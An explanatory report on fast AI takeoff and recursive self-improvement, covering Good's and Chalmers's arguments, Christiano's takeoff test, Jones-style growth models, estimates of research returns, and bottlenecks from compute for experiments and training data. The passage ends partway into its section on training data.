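# Fast AI takeoff: how rapid self-improvement could happen, what it would mean for society, and how framing shapes expectations

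## What a fast takeoff is and how it differs from an early arrival

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human level at research to far above it. In a fast takeoff, AI systems do the research that improves AI, and progress that would otherwise take years happens within months. Most accounts put artificial general intelligence (AGI) near the start of this period and superintelligence at its end. AGI is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Some researchers expect the move from AGI to superintelligence to take months, others expect it to take many years, and some doubt that there will be a takeoff at all.

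### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

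Forty-five years later, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) analysed the argument in *The Singularity* to find where a critic could resist it. He starts with AI₁, the first machine more intelligent than any human, and defines δ as the gap in intelligence between AI₁ and its creator. If each machine can build a successor smarter than itself by at least δ, then AI₁ builds AI₂, AI₂ builds AI₃, and after enough rounds the series reaches superintelligence. Chalmers uses that term for a system as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The conclusion assumes that nothing interrupts the series, but wars, bans or lack of interest could.

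The argument depends on the assumption that each machine can repeat the step. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It might be false because intelligence has a ceiling, because smarter systems are not reliably better designers, or because returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains never make the machines more than about 21% smarter than they were before the first gain.

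Chalmers thought a weaker premise would be enough. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system and for a limited number of steps, provided those steps are enough to reach superintelligence. It also does not have to be about general intelligence. Any ability that helps to produce more of itself could drive the process, and Chalmers suggests programming. Other abilities would then improve only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability, which Chalmers found more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

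The philosopher David Thorstad is not persuaded. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, holds that the argument needs scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the case for scepticism. This is a dispute about how research responds when researchers get better, and in principle somebody could measure that. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a ratio for the purpose:

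R = χa / σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI research ability could add to later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if the result is above 1, and fades if it is below 1, as in Chalmers's shrinking series.

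The talk of infinity comes from a second argument, often presented alongside Good's. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of work by its designers, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years. As Chalmers points out, physics rules out infinite growth, though it may still allow machines far beyond the human brain. Some economists still reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time. The term more commonly means an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less, which doesn't require infinite growth.

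### When it starts and how fast it goes

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. That was a timeline, a forecast of when AI would reach a given level of ability, and it was wrong. His argument about what would happen after such a machine was built is a claim about takeoff speed, and the missed date does not affect it.

When AI reaches the level of a good human researcher and how fast it improves afterward are different questions. In a hypothetical example, AI could reach that level in either 2028 or 2045, and the takeoff that follows could last either one year or fifteen. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives rough ranges for these durations. Believers in faster takeoffs expect an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, while believers in slower ones expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20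 years.

| | Takeoff lasts 1 year | Takeoff lasts 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level research AI in 2028 | Superintelligence in 2029 | Superintelligence in 2043 |
| Human-level research AI in 2045 | Superintelligence in 2046 | Superintelligence in 2060 |

In the early, slow case, people live with machines at or above their own level for fifteen years, compared with one year in the late, fast case, even though the two cases end only three years apart. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) favors a gradual transition partly because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place. Sam Altman, the company's head, wrote that many at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations. One reason was that an early start leaves less of a "compute overhang", a stock of idle or underused computing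 power that a new method could use all at once.

When a takeoff starts and how fast it goes are separate questions, but their answers are related. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a comparison of scenarios from the research institute Forethought, says that a takeoff that begins after 2045 would probably be slower than one that begins soon. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth path can reach fully capable AI sooner than a sudden one, if partly capable AI helps researchers along the way. It opens with an account of years spent hearing "slow takeoff" as "long timelines". Someone who thinks every improvement in AI is hard to make will still expect a takeoff to both start late and proceed slowly.

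The view that AGI will arrive early is no longer a minority opinion, but agreement about when it will arrive can hide disagreement about how fast change will follow. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI expect AGI very soon but think it will take very long to transform the world. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since people who predict AGI within a year or two tend to define it less demandingly, which makes the remaining progress to superintelligence look longer. But some of the disagreement is real. Some people expect AGI to be the next invention that keeps rich economies growing at 2% a year, while others expect it to bring centuries' worth of technology within months.

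### Christiano's test

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted takeoffs by duration, with fast ones lasting minutes to days, moderate ones months or years, and slow ones decades or centuries. But it is hard to tell when a takeoff begins and ends. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that needs no definition of intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

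The word "complete" matters because any year in which output doubles belongs to a four-year stretch in which it also doubles. The four years therefore have to end before the one-year doubling begins. If output grows by 19% a year for four years, which doubles it, and then doubles again in the fifth, the takeoff is slow. If output grows at its usual pace until the year in which it doubles, the takeoff is fast. So the test has more to do with smoothness than with duration. The textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treats speed and continuity as separate properties because even very rapid progress can come without a jump. The test also assumes that some takeoff happens. Read literally, it would count a future in which output never doubled in four years as "fast".

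Even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would be faster than any growth in economic history, because doubling the economy in four years takes growth of 19% a year. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, which is growth of a little under 5% a year. According to 80,000 Hours, growth was close to zero before farming, perhaps 0.1% a year after it, and above 1% a year from the industrial revolution onward.

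Historically, economic growth has usually followed the gradual pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo, working for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of world output for periods in which the economy doubled without first having doubled over a span four times as long. He found only two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. The records for both are very sparse, and both periods lasted a thousand years or more.

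Why would anyone expect a break with the pattern? Christiano (2018), in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, locates the disagreement in the period before powerful AGI. A worse version of a thing is usually easier to build and nearly as useful, so weaker AI should have transformed the world already by the time AGI appears. Nuclear weapons are the biggest exception Christiano sees in the historical record. The best opposing argument, in Christiano's view, is the comparison of humans with chimpanzees: if slightly weaker AI stands to AGI as a chimpanzee does to a human, it will be of little use until the last step. Christiano thinks the analogy weak, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas companies will select their AI systems for usefulness at every stage. (The quarrel is older than the test. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff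 Speeds* begins the story with Hanson's debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008.)

World output is an imperfect measure of takeoff speed. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If everything else stays at 100, and the AI part starts at 1 and quadruples every year, total output runs 101, 104, 116, 164, 356. Output more than doubles in the last year without having doubled over any earlier four-year period, so Christiano's test counts the takeoff as fast, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, avoids this problem by measuring what AI can do instead. He defines takeoff as the time from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could do all of them.

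### How developers make and improve an AI system

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. During training, computers process huge amounts of data and adjust these numbers to improve the model's predictions and answers. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model, called inference, takes much less computing per answer, so the chips that trained one model can run a great many copies of it.

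Researchers also need computing power, or compute, for experiments. They have to test their ideas for better training methods, usually in smaller training runs, and most ideas fail. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes training compute, inference compute and experimental compute, and notes that laboratories often use a large share of their chips for experiments. A shortage of any one of the three could hold back progress even if the others were plentiful.

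A developer can get a better model by using more compute, by using more or better data, or by finding methods that do more with the same compute. The last of these is algorithmic efficiency, written *A*. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability:

A = 1 / (training compute needed for a fixed level of ability)

If a task that once needed 1,000 units of compute now needs 10, *A* has risen a hundredfold. By 2026, the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700. On this measure, *A* grew about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The figure measures one narrow skill at the level of an old, small model, and progress on other abilities or at larger scales may have been faster or slower.

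Gains from more chips and more efficient methods multiply, so a developer with ten times as many chips and methods ten times as efficient can train as if it had a hundred times the chips. Davidson calls this combined quantity "effective compute". Better methods also reduce the compute needed to run models. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of models a fixed set of chips can run has more than tripled every year for five years. At that rate, chips that can run 10 million AI workers could run about 270 million after three years of progress.

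Adding chips requires factories, electricity and a lot of money, but a better algorithm is code that a company can run on the chips it already owns. Finding a better algorithm takes research and experiments, and AI now does some of that research.

### What "recursive self-improvement" means

AI helping to make better AI is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham collected the vocabulary of 28 works, from Good's paper onwards, and found that most terms appear only once. RSI is one of the few that caught on, but people use it for quite different things.

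Cunningham and a co-author explain the confusion in a research note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Everyone agrees that in RSI, what models can do feeds back into how models improve. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, count any such feedback as RSI. The researcher Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Clark has since distinguished this "maximalist" RSI from a "prosaic" RSI, in which AI compounds the productivity of the laboratories.

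So whether a laboratory is doing RSI depends on the definition. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun observes that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. This is RSI in the broad sense, but not in the strict sense as long as people direct the work.

From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" in the broad sense of AI helping to make better AI, at any degree of automation. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the stronger condition, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

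Full automation does not guarantee that condition. Cunningham and colleagues count Good among those who assumed it did, but their models show that progress could slow even under full automation if ideas become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Nor does the condition require full automation. Burtsev models the improvement of a whole research system, which may include people, and gains can compound in it as long as the staff test and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently.

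## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress

A company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. If the model can do the work of an AI researcher, each copy adds to the company's research staff. The copies write code, run experiments and look for methods that get more out of the same chips. When they find one, the company can use it to build a replacement model that does better research or needs fewer chips per copy. The company then has more or better researchers without hiring people or buying chips.

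Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this kind of feedback is not new, since engineers have long used better chips to run better chip-design tools. People still did most of the work in that loop. As AI takes over more of AI research, each software improvement speeds up more of the work that produces the next one. The loop is also shorter for software than for hardware, because making a better chip usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

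### How many researchers one company could run

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day for a human researcher. Dividing one number by the other gives the size of the workforce:

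10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The estimate is 20 million, but the assumed number of tokens in a researcher-day could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers today.

The division assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much computing power to run as current models do, and that the company uses all of its capacity for research and none for its customers. The first assumption could easily be wrong for early systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers an early system that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies of it would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

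But running costs have been falling fast. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of performance drops by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, with a substantial part of the decline coming from software. At those rates, a fixed budget would run a hundred times as many AI researchers after eight months to two years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

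A workforce a hundred times larger would not make progress a hundred times faster, because some of the researchers would duplicate each other's work and the easiest discoveries would soon run out.

### The growth model

Eth and Davidson illustrate the problem with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers because the easy ideas are gone, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps growing.

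If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the pattern holds, each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before it. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling. Each doubling would take the same amount of time if it needed exactly twice as many papers as the last.

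Economists have a more general version of this, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which *A* rises. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some repeat each other's work or wait for one another. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

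The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate unless research labour grows to make up for it. There is a lot of evidence for this effect. According to Chan and colleagues, *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate.

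When people do the research, better software does not by itself produce more researchers. With a fixed number of them, *E* stays put while *A* rises, so the growth rate falls. Full automation changes this because the researchers are themselves software. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them. *E* is then proportional to *A*, or E = kA, where the constant *k* depends on the stock of chips. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

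growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

r = λ / β

The parameter *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of *A* takes less time than the last. If it is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, though *A* keeps rising.

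(The letter has a second meaning in this literature. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same equation but uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The dividing line is 1 on either definition, but other values need converting.)

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three fields of AI research and make *r* about 1.39. Since λ − β is 0.39, every doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training.

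For progress to run ten times as fast, *A* has to double about 8.5 times. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Growth can slow if extra researchers add less. If λ is half as large, at 0.70, and β stays at 1.01, then *r* is about 0.69 and each doubling takes 24% longer than the one before. The table compares the two cases with steady growth.

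| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.6 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 6.9 months |
| Fourth doubling | 2.0 months | 4.5 months | 8.6 months |
| Rise in A after 17 months | about 500-fold | about 14-fold | about 8-fold |
| Pace after 17 months, compared with the start | about 11 times | unchanged | about half |

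The value of 1.40 for λ is odd because Jones's model normally caps λ at 1. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each extra researcher made the others more productive. The data cannot determine λ and β separately, and researchers put more trust in their ratio, *r*. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference, λ − β. If both exponents were half as large, *r* would still be 1.39, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. The 17-month estimate is therefore less certain than the claim that progress would accelerate.

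Like the earlier example of ever-faster computers, the accelerating case reaches infinity in a finite time, here about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. A model can describe a period of rapid growth well even if it fails later, just as exponential growth often describes the start of a process that eventually levels off. Some limit, such as a ceiling on efficiency or a minimum time for each round of the loop, has to take effect before the 19 months are up.

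*r* can't stay above 1 forever, because a fixed set of chips can only do so much. Eth and Davidson suspect that the limit is far away. They estimate that a human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs of early 2025 used close to 10²⁶. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore allow about a hundredfold improvement, and more for systems that use more computing. A hundredfold improvement is a little under seven doublings, and the worked example needs eight or nine to reach tenfold speed. To get that far, AI would have to learn more efficiently than people do or start from a larger training run. Nothing obvious rules that out, but there is less room for improvement than one would expect from talk of distant physical limits.

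### Fast progress without acceleration

Software could improve very quickly for a year even if *r* is below 1. The worked example starts from today's pace, which assumes that replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI researchers makes no immediate difference. Eth and Davidson instead suppose, for illustration, that full automation cuts the first doubling to one month. With *r* at 0.7, and ignoring duplicated effort, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, which they consider roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems from software and hardware together.

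They also try a more extreme case, in which the first doubling takes three days and *r* is 0.9. The first year brings about 30 doublings, or five years of progress at their estimate of the current rate. The second year brings another year and a half of progress, and the third about one year. The loop is too weak to sustain itself, but for people living through the first year, the initial jump in the size of the workforce would matter more than whether *r* was above or below 1.

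With *r* at 3, by contrast, a first doubling of one month leads to doublings of 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### What the estimates of r rest on

Nobody has to wait for full automation to estimate *r*. If research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, E^λ and A^β have to grow equally fast, and it follows that

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort

Forethought applies this to algorithms in general. The typical class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. That gives an *r* of about 4, though Eth and Davidson warn against relying on such a rough comparison.

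In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, made more careful estimates of *r* for three fields of AI, using publication records as a proxy for research labour. The worked example is based on these estimates. Chan and colleagues report that the central values ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. It was 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Acceleration is therefore the better guess in all three fields, but the data for computer vision and reinforcement learning are also compatible with progress that fades.

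Eth and Davidson's own best guess for *r* is higher, roughly 1 to 4. They start from similar figures and adjust upwards because most measurements leave out improvements made after a model's main training and only partly capture new abilities. They think each adjustment could double *r*, but neither comes from a direct measurement. They also cite an estimate of only 0.8 for computer chess, where researchers have unusually good records of progress.

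Publication records are a poor measure of research effort. Ideas cross from one field to another, so a count of papers on language misses computer vision work that was later used in language models. A broader count includes people whose work has no bearing on the problem. These errors wouldn't matter if the number of relevant researchers grew at the same rate as the number counted, but nobody knows whether it did. The data on progress is also limited. Ho and Whitfill had only average growth rates for software, not year-by-year measurements, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

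Growth in computing power causes a bigger problem for estimates of *r*. Laboratories were adding chips while these improvements appeared, which let them run more and larger experiments. Some improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind modern language models), also help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Crediting all of this progress to researchers makes the estimate of *r* too high for a world in which the number of researchers grows but the number of chips does not.

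Ho and Whitfill tried counting computing power as an input alongside labour. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. They gave computing a weight of two thirds, based on its share of research spending. With that weighting, the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, so *r* is just below 1.

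Holding the chips fixed lowers the result much further. With a weight of one third on labour, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total research input by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) is 1.26. This cuts the effective value of *r* to a third, so the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, below the fading case in the table.

That result depends on an assumption about how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, and the evidence on this is mixed. Millions of AI researchers might choose their experiments better or learn more from small ones. Even so, the published values above 1 show only that software could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if computing power for experiments were not a serious constraint.

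The model may also fail at the speeds of a fast takeoff, since economists have checked it against growth of a few percent a year. Some problems have to be solved in order and every experiment takes time to run, but the model sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It therefore implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

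The software quality that *A* stands for has several parts. The size of an AI workforce depends on how much compute the models need to run, but the published estimates of *r* for AI mostly use the compute needed for training. Neither directly measures how good the models are at research. Ord therefore says the standard model describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers explodes but their intelligence need not change.

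Eth and Davidson count a gain in ability as one doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's research output as running twice as many copies would. This puts gains in ability and gains in the number of copies on one scale, but it doesn't provide a way to measure a gain in ability. Chan and colleagues note that a great many mediocre researchers might never replace one genius, in which case greater ability could be worth far more than greater numbers.

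Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model around that objection. If only the total amount of research labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks.

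The tasks in this model depend on one another, so a surplus of one kind of work cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. If AI needs less compute to run but learns no new tasks, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of progress. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work, and the AI workforce does not grow. Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of *r*, and a software-driven intelligence explosion requires both to be above 1. The explosion can happen without full automation, as long as the share of work left to people shrinks fast enough.

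Tadepalli calculates the return on efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by that of research staff, 0.86 a year. Both are continuous rates, and the result is 1.07. For capability there is no list of AI research tasks to count, so Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If longer tasks are rarer in the pattern that METR's own tasks suggest, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Tadepalli credits a little under half of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to computing power, and arrives at a return on capability of 3.45.

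Both central values are above 1, but the uncertainty is large, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate one. The simulations are more informative about which kind of progress would hold the other back, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them.

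Ord treats the standard model as a lower bound on the speed of progress, because AI researchers that can make themselves more numerous can also make themselves smarter, and would presumably do whichever helped more. That holds if AI can already do every part of the research, but if some tasks still need people, a model that counts only efficiency can overstate the speed of progress because it leaves out the work that extra copies cannot do.

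Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments and never reaches full automation. It would treat an AI with better judgment than any human researcher about what to try next as only a more efficient worker on that task, although some forecasts expect such judgment to cause much of the acceleration.

The model's results depend most on the growth rate of efficiency, which is also the number for which estimates vary most. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The four estimates that Tadepalli combines range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without later innovations to measure what each contributed. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and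 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. Only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If that is right, much of the measured progress in software depended on larger training runs, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not count on repeating it.

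## What could slow the loop: computing power, data, hard tasks and time

If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold and the stock of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. The simplest form of the growth model leaves out this limit because labour is its only input. It also leaves out training data, work AI cannot yet do, and the time each round of the loop takes. Chan and colleagues count all of these among the frictions that could hold back an intelligence explosion, and describe the evidence on most of them as mixed, indirect or missing.

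### Computing power for experiments

A shortage of chips matters less if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. (The σ in Burtsev's ratio is a different quantity.) The usual formula for combining two inputs is

research effort = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

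where *K* is computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour and γ is the weight on computing. The table shows how much research effort grows when labour grows and computing does not, with equal weights on the two.

| σ | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times the effort | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | just under 2 times |
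| 0 | no change | no change |

If the elasticity of substitution between the inputs is above 1, they are substitutes, and adding researchers always helps a good deal. The inputs are complements if it is below 1, and research effort then reaches a ceiling no matter how many researchers join.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a company with a fixed stock of chips and AI that can fully replace its researchers. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, progress accelerates only if *r* multiplied by labour's share of the research input is above 1. This multiplication cut the estimates of *r* to a third in the previous section. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed staff of human researchers could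 set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from how laboratories respond to prices. If a laboratory minimises its costs, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing should raise its computing per employee by σ percent. They collected 27 observations from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

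The estimate of σ was 2.58 when the input was raw computing power, which makes computing power and researchers good substitutes. It was −0.10 when the input was the number of experiments at the scale of the laboratory's largest training runs. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

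The same history supports both answers because training runs grew so quickly. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and laboratories spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if computing can replace labour. But a single experiment at the scale of the latest model became more expensive, even relative to wages. If laboratories spend a growing share of their budgets on something as its relative price rises, that suggests it has no substitute.

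Both estimates have weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research computing, so they assumed that each year every laboratory used a third as much computing for research as for training. The news site The Information reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. The assumption holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the regression. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

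The raw-computing estimate rests on better data, but if it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer. The estimate is also unstable, because a different way of calculating the price of computing lowers it to 0.89, across the threshold that determines whether an explosion is plausible. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check. That description fits the results for DeepMind alone, which are 2.30 for raw computing and −0.01 with the size of training runs included, but it does not fit the change in the price calculation.

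The two models differ on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. If they do, more efficient algorithms don't remove the limit on experiments, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. Extrapolating from smaller experiments helps, but only once. A laboratory that learns to predict frontier results from runs a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many experiments, and then it faces the same limit again. To keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments.

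Small experiments have a mixed record, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) discusses one success and one failure. It compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. This widening gap was visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are tiny by current standards. Small experiments were less reliable for deciding how to divide computing between a bigger model and more data. An influential 2020 rule put too little into data, partly because it was based on small models, and laboratories that followed it wasted more computing as their training runs grew. The corrected rule, known as Chinchilla scaling,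 came in 2022.

An algorithm's value can also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and improves it a thousandfold in a run of 10²⁵. Researchers have to test such a method at many sizes to learn how much it helps. Even if they discover it by thought alone, they get the larger benefit only by training at the larger scale.

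Most past progress appears to have come from such methods. The revised version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues accounts for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over the LSTM at the scale of 2023's training runs, about half the earlier total. The transformer contributed 352-fold and Chinchilla scaling another 3.7-fold, together 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At small scales, all the innovations they tested or found in the literature together give less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the individual changes they tested improved efficiency less than twofold, and their effects partly overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all the changes improved only 7.9-fold. An AI workforce that produced many small improvements could therefore make less progress than the number of its discoveries would suggest.

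The large figures are extrapolations from those tiny models, and the study does not measure improvements that developers make after the main training stage. Still, even researchers who expect an explosion take the problem seriously. In an article on data limits, Forethought considers the possibility that algorithms would have improved half as fast if training runs had stayed the same size. That would halve the central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.6 to 0.95, which Forethought concludes "could very plausibly block" a software-driven explosion.

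### Training data

Language models got most of their knowledge from human writing, which is in short supply. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028.

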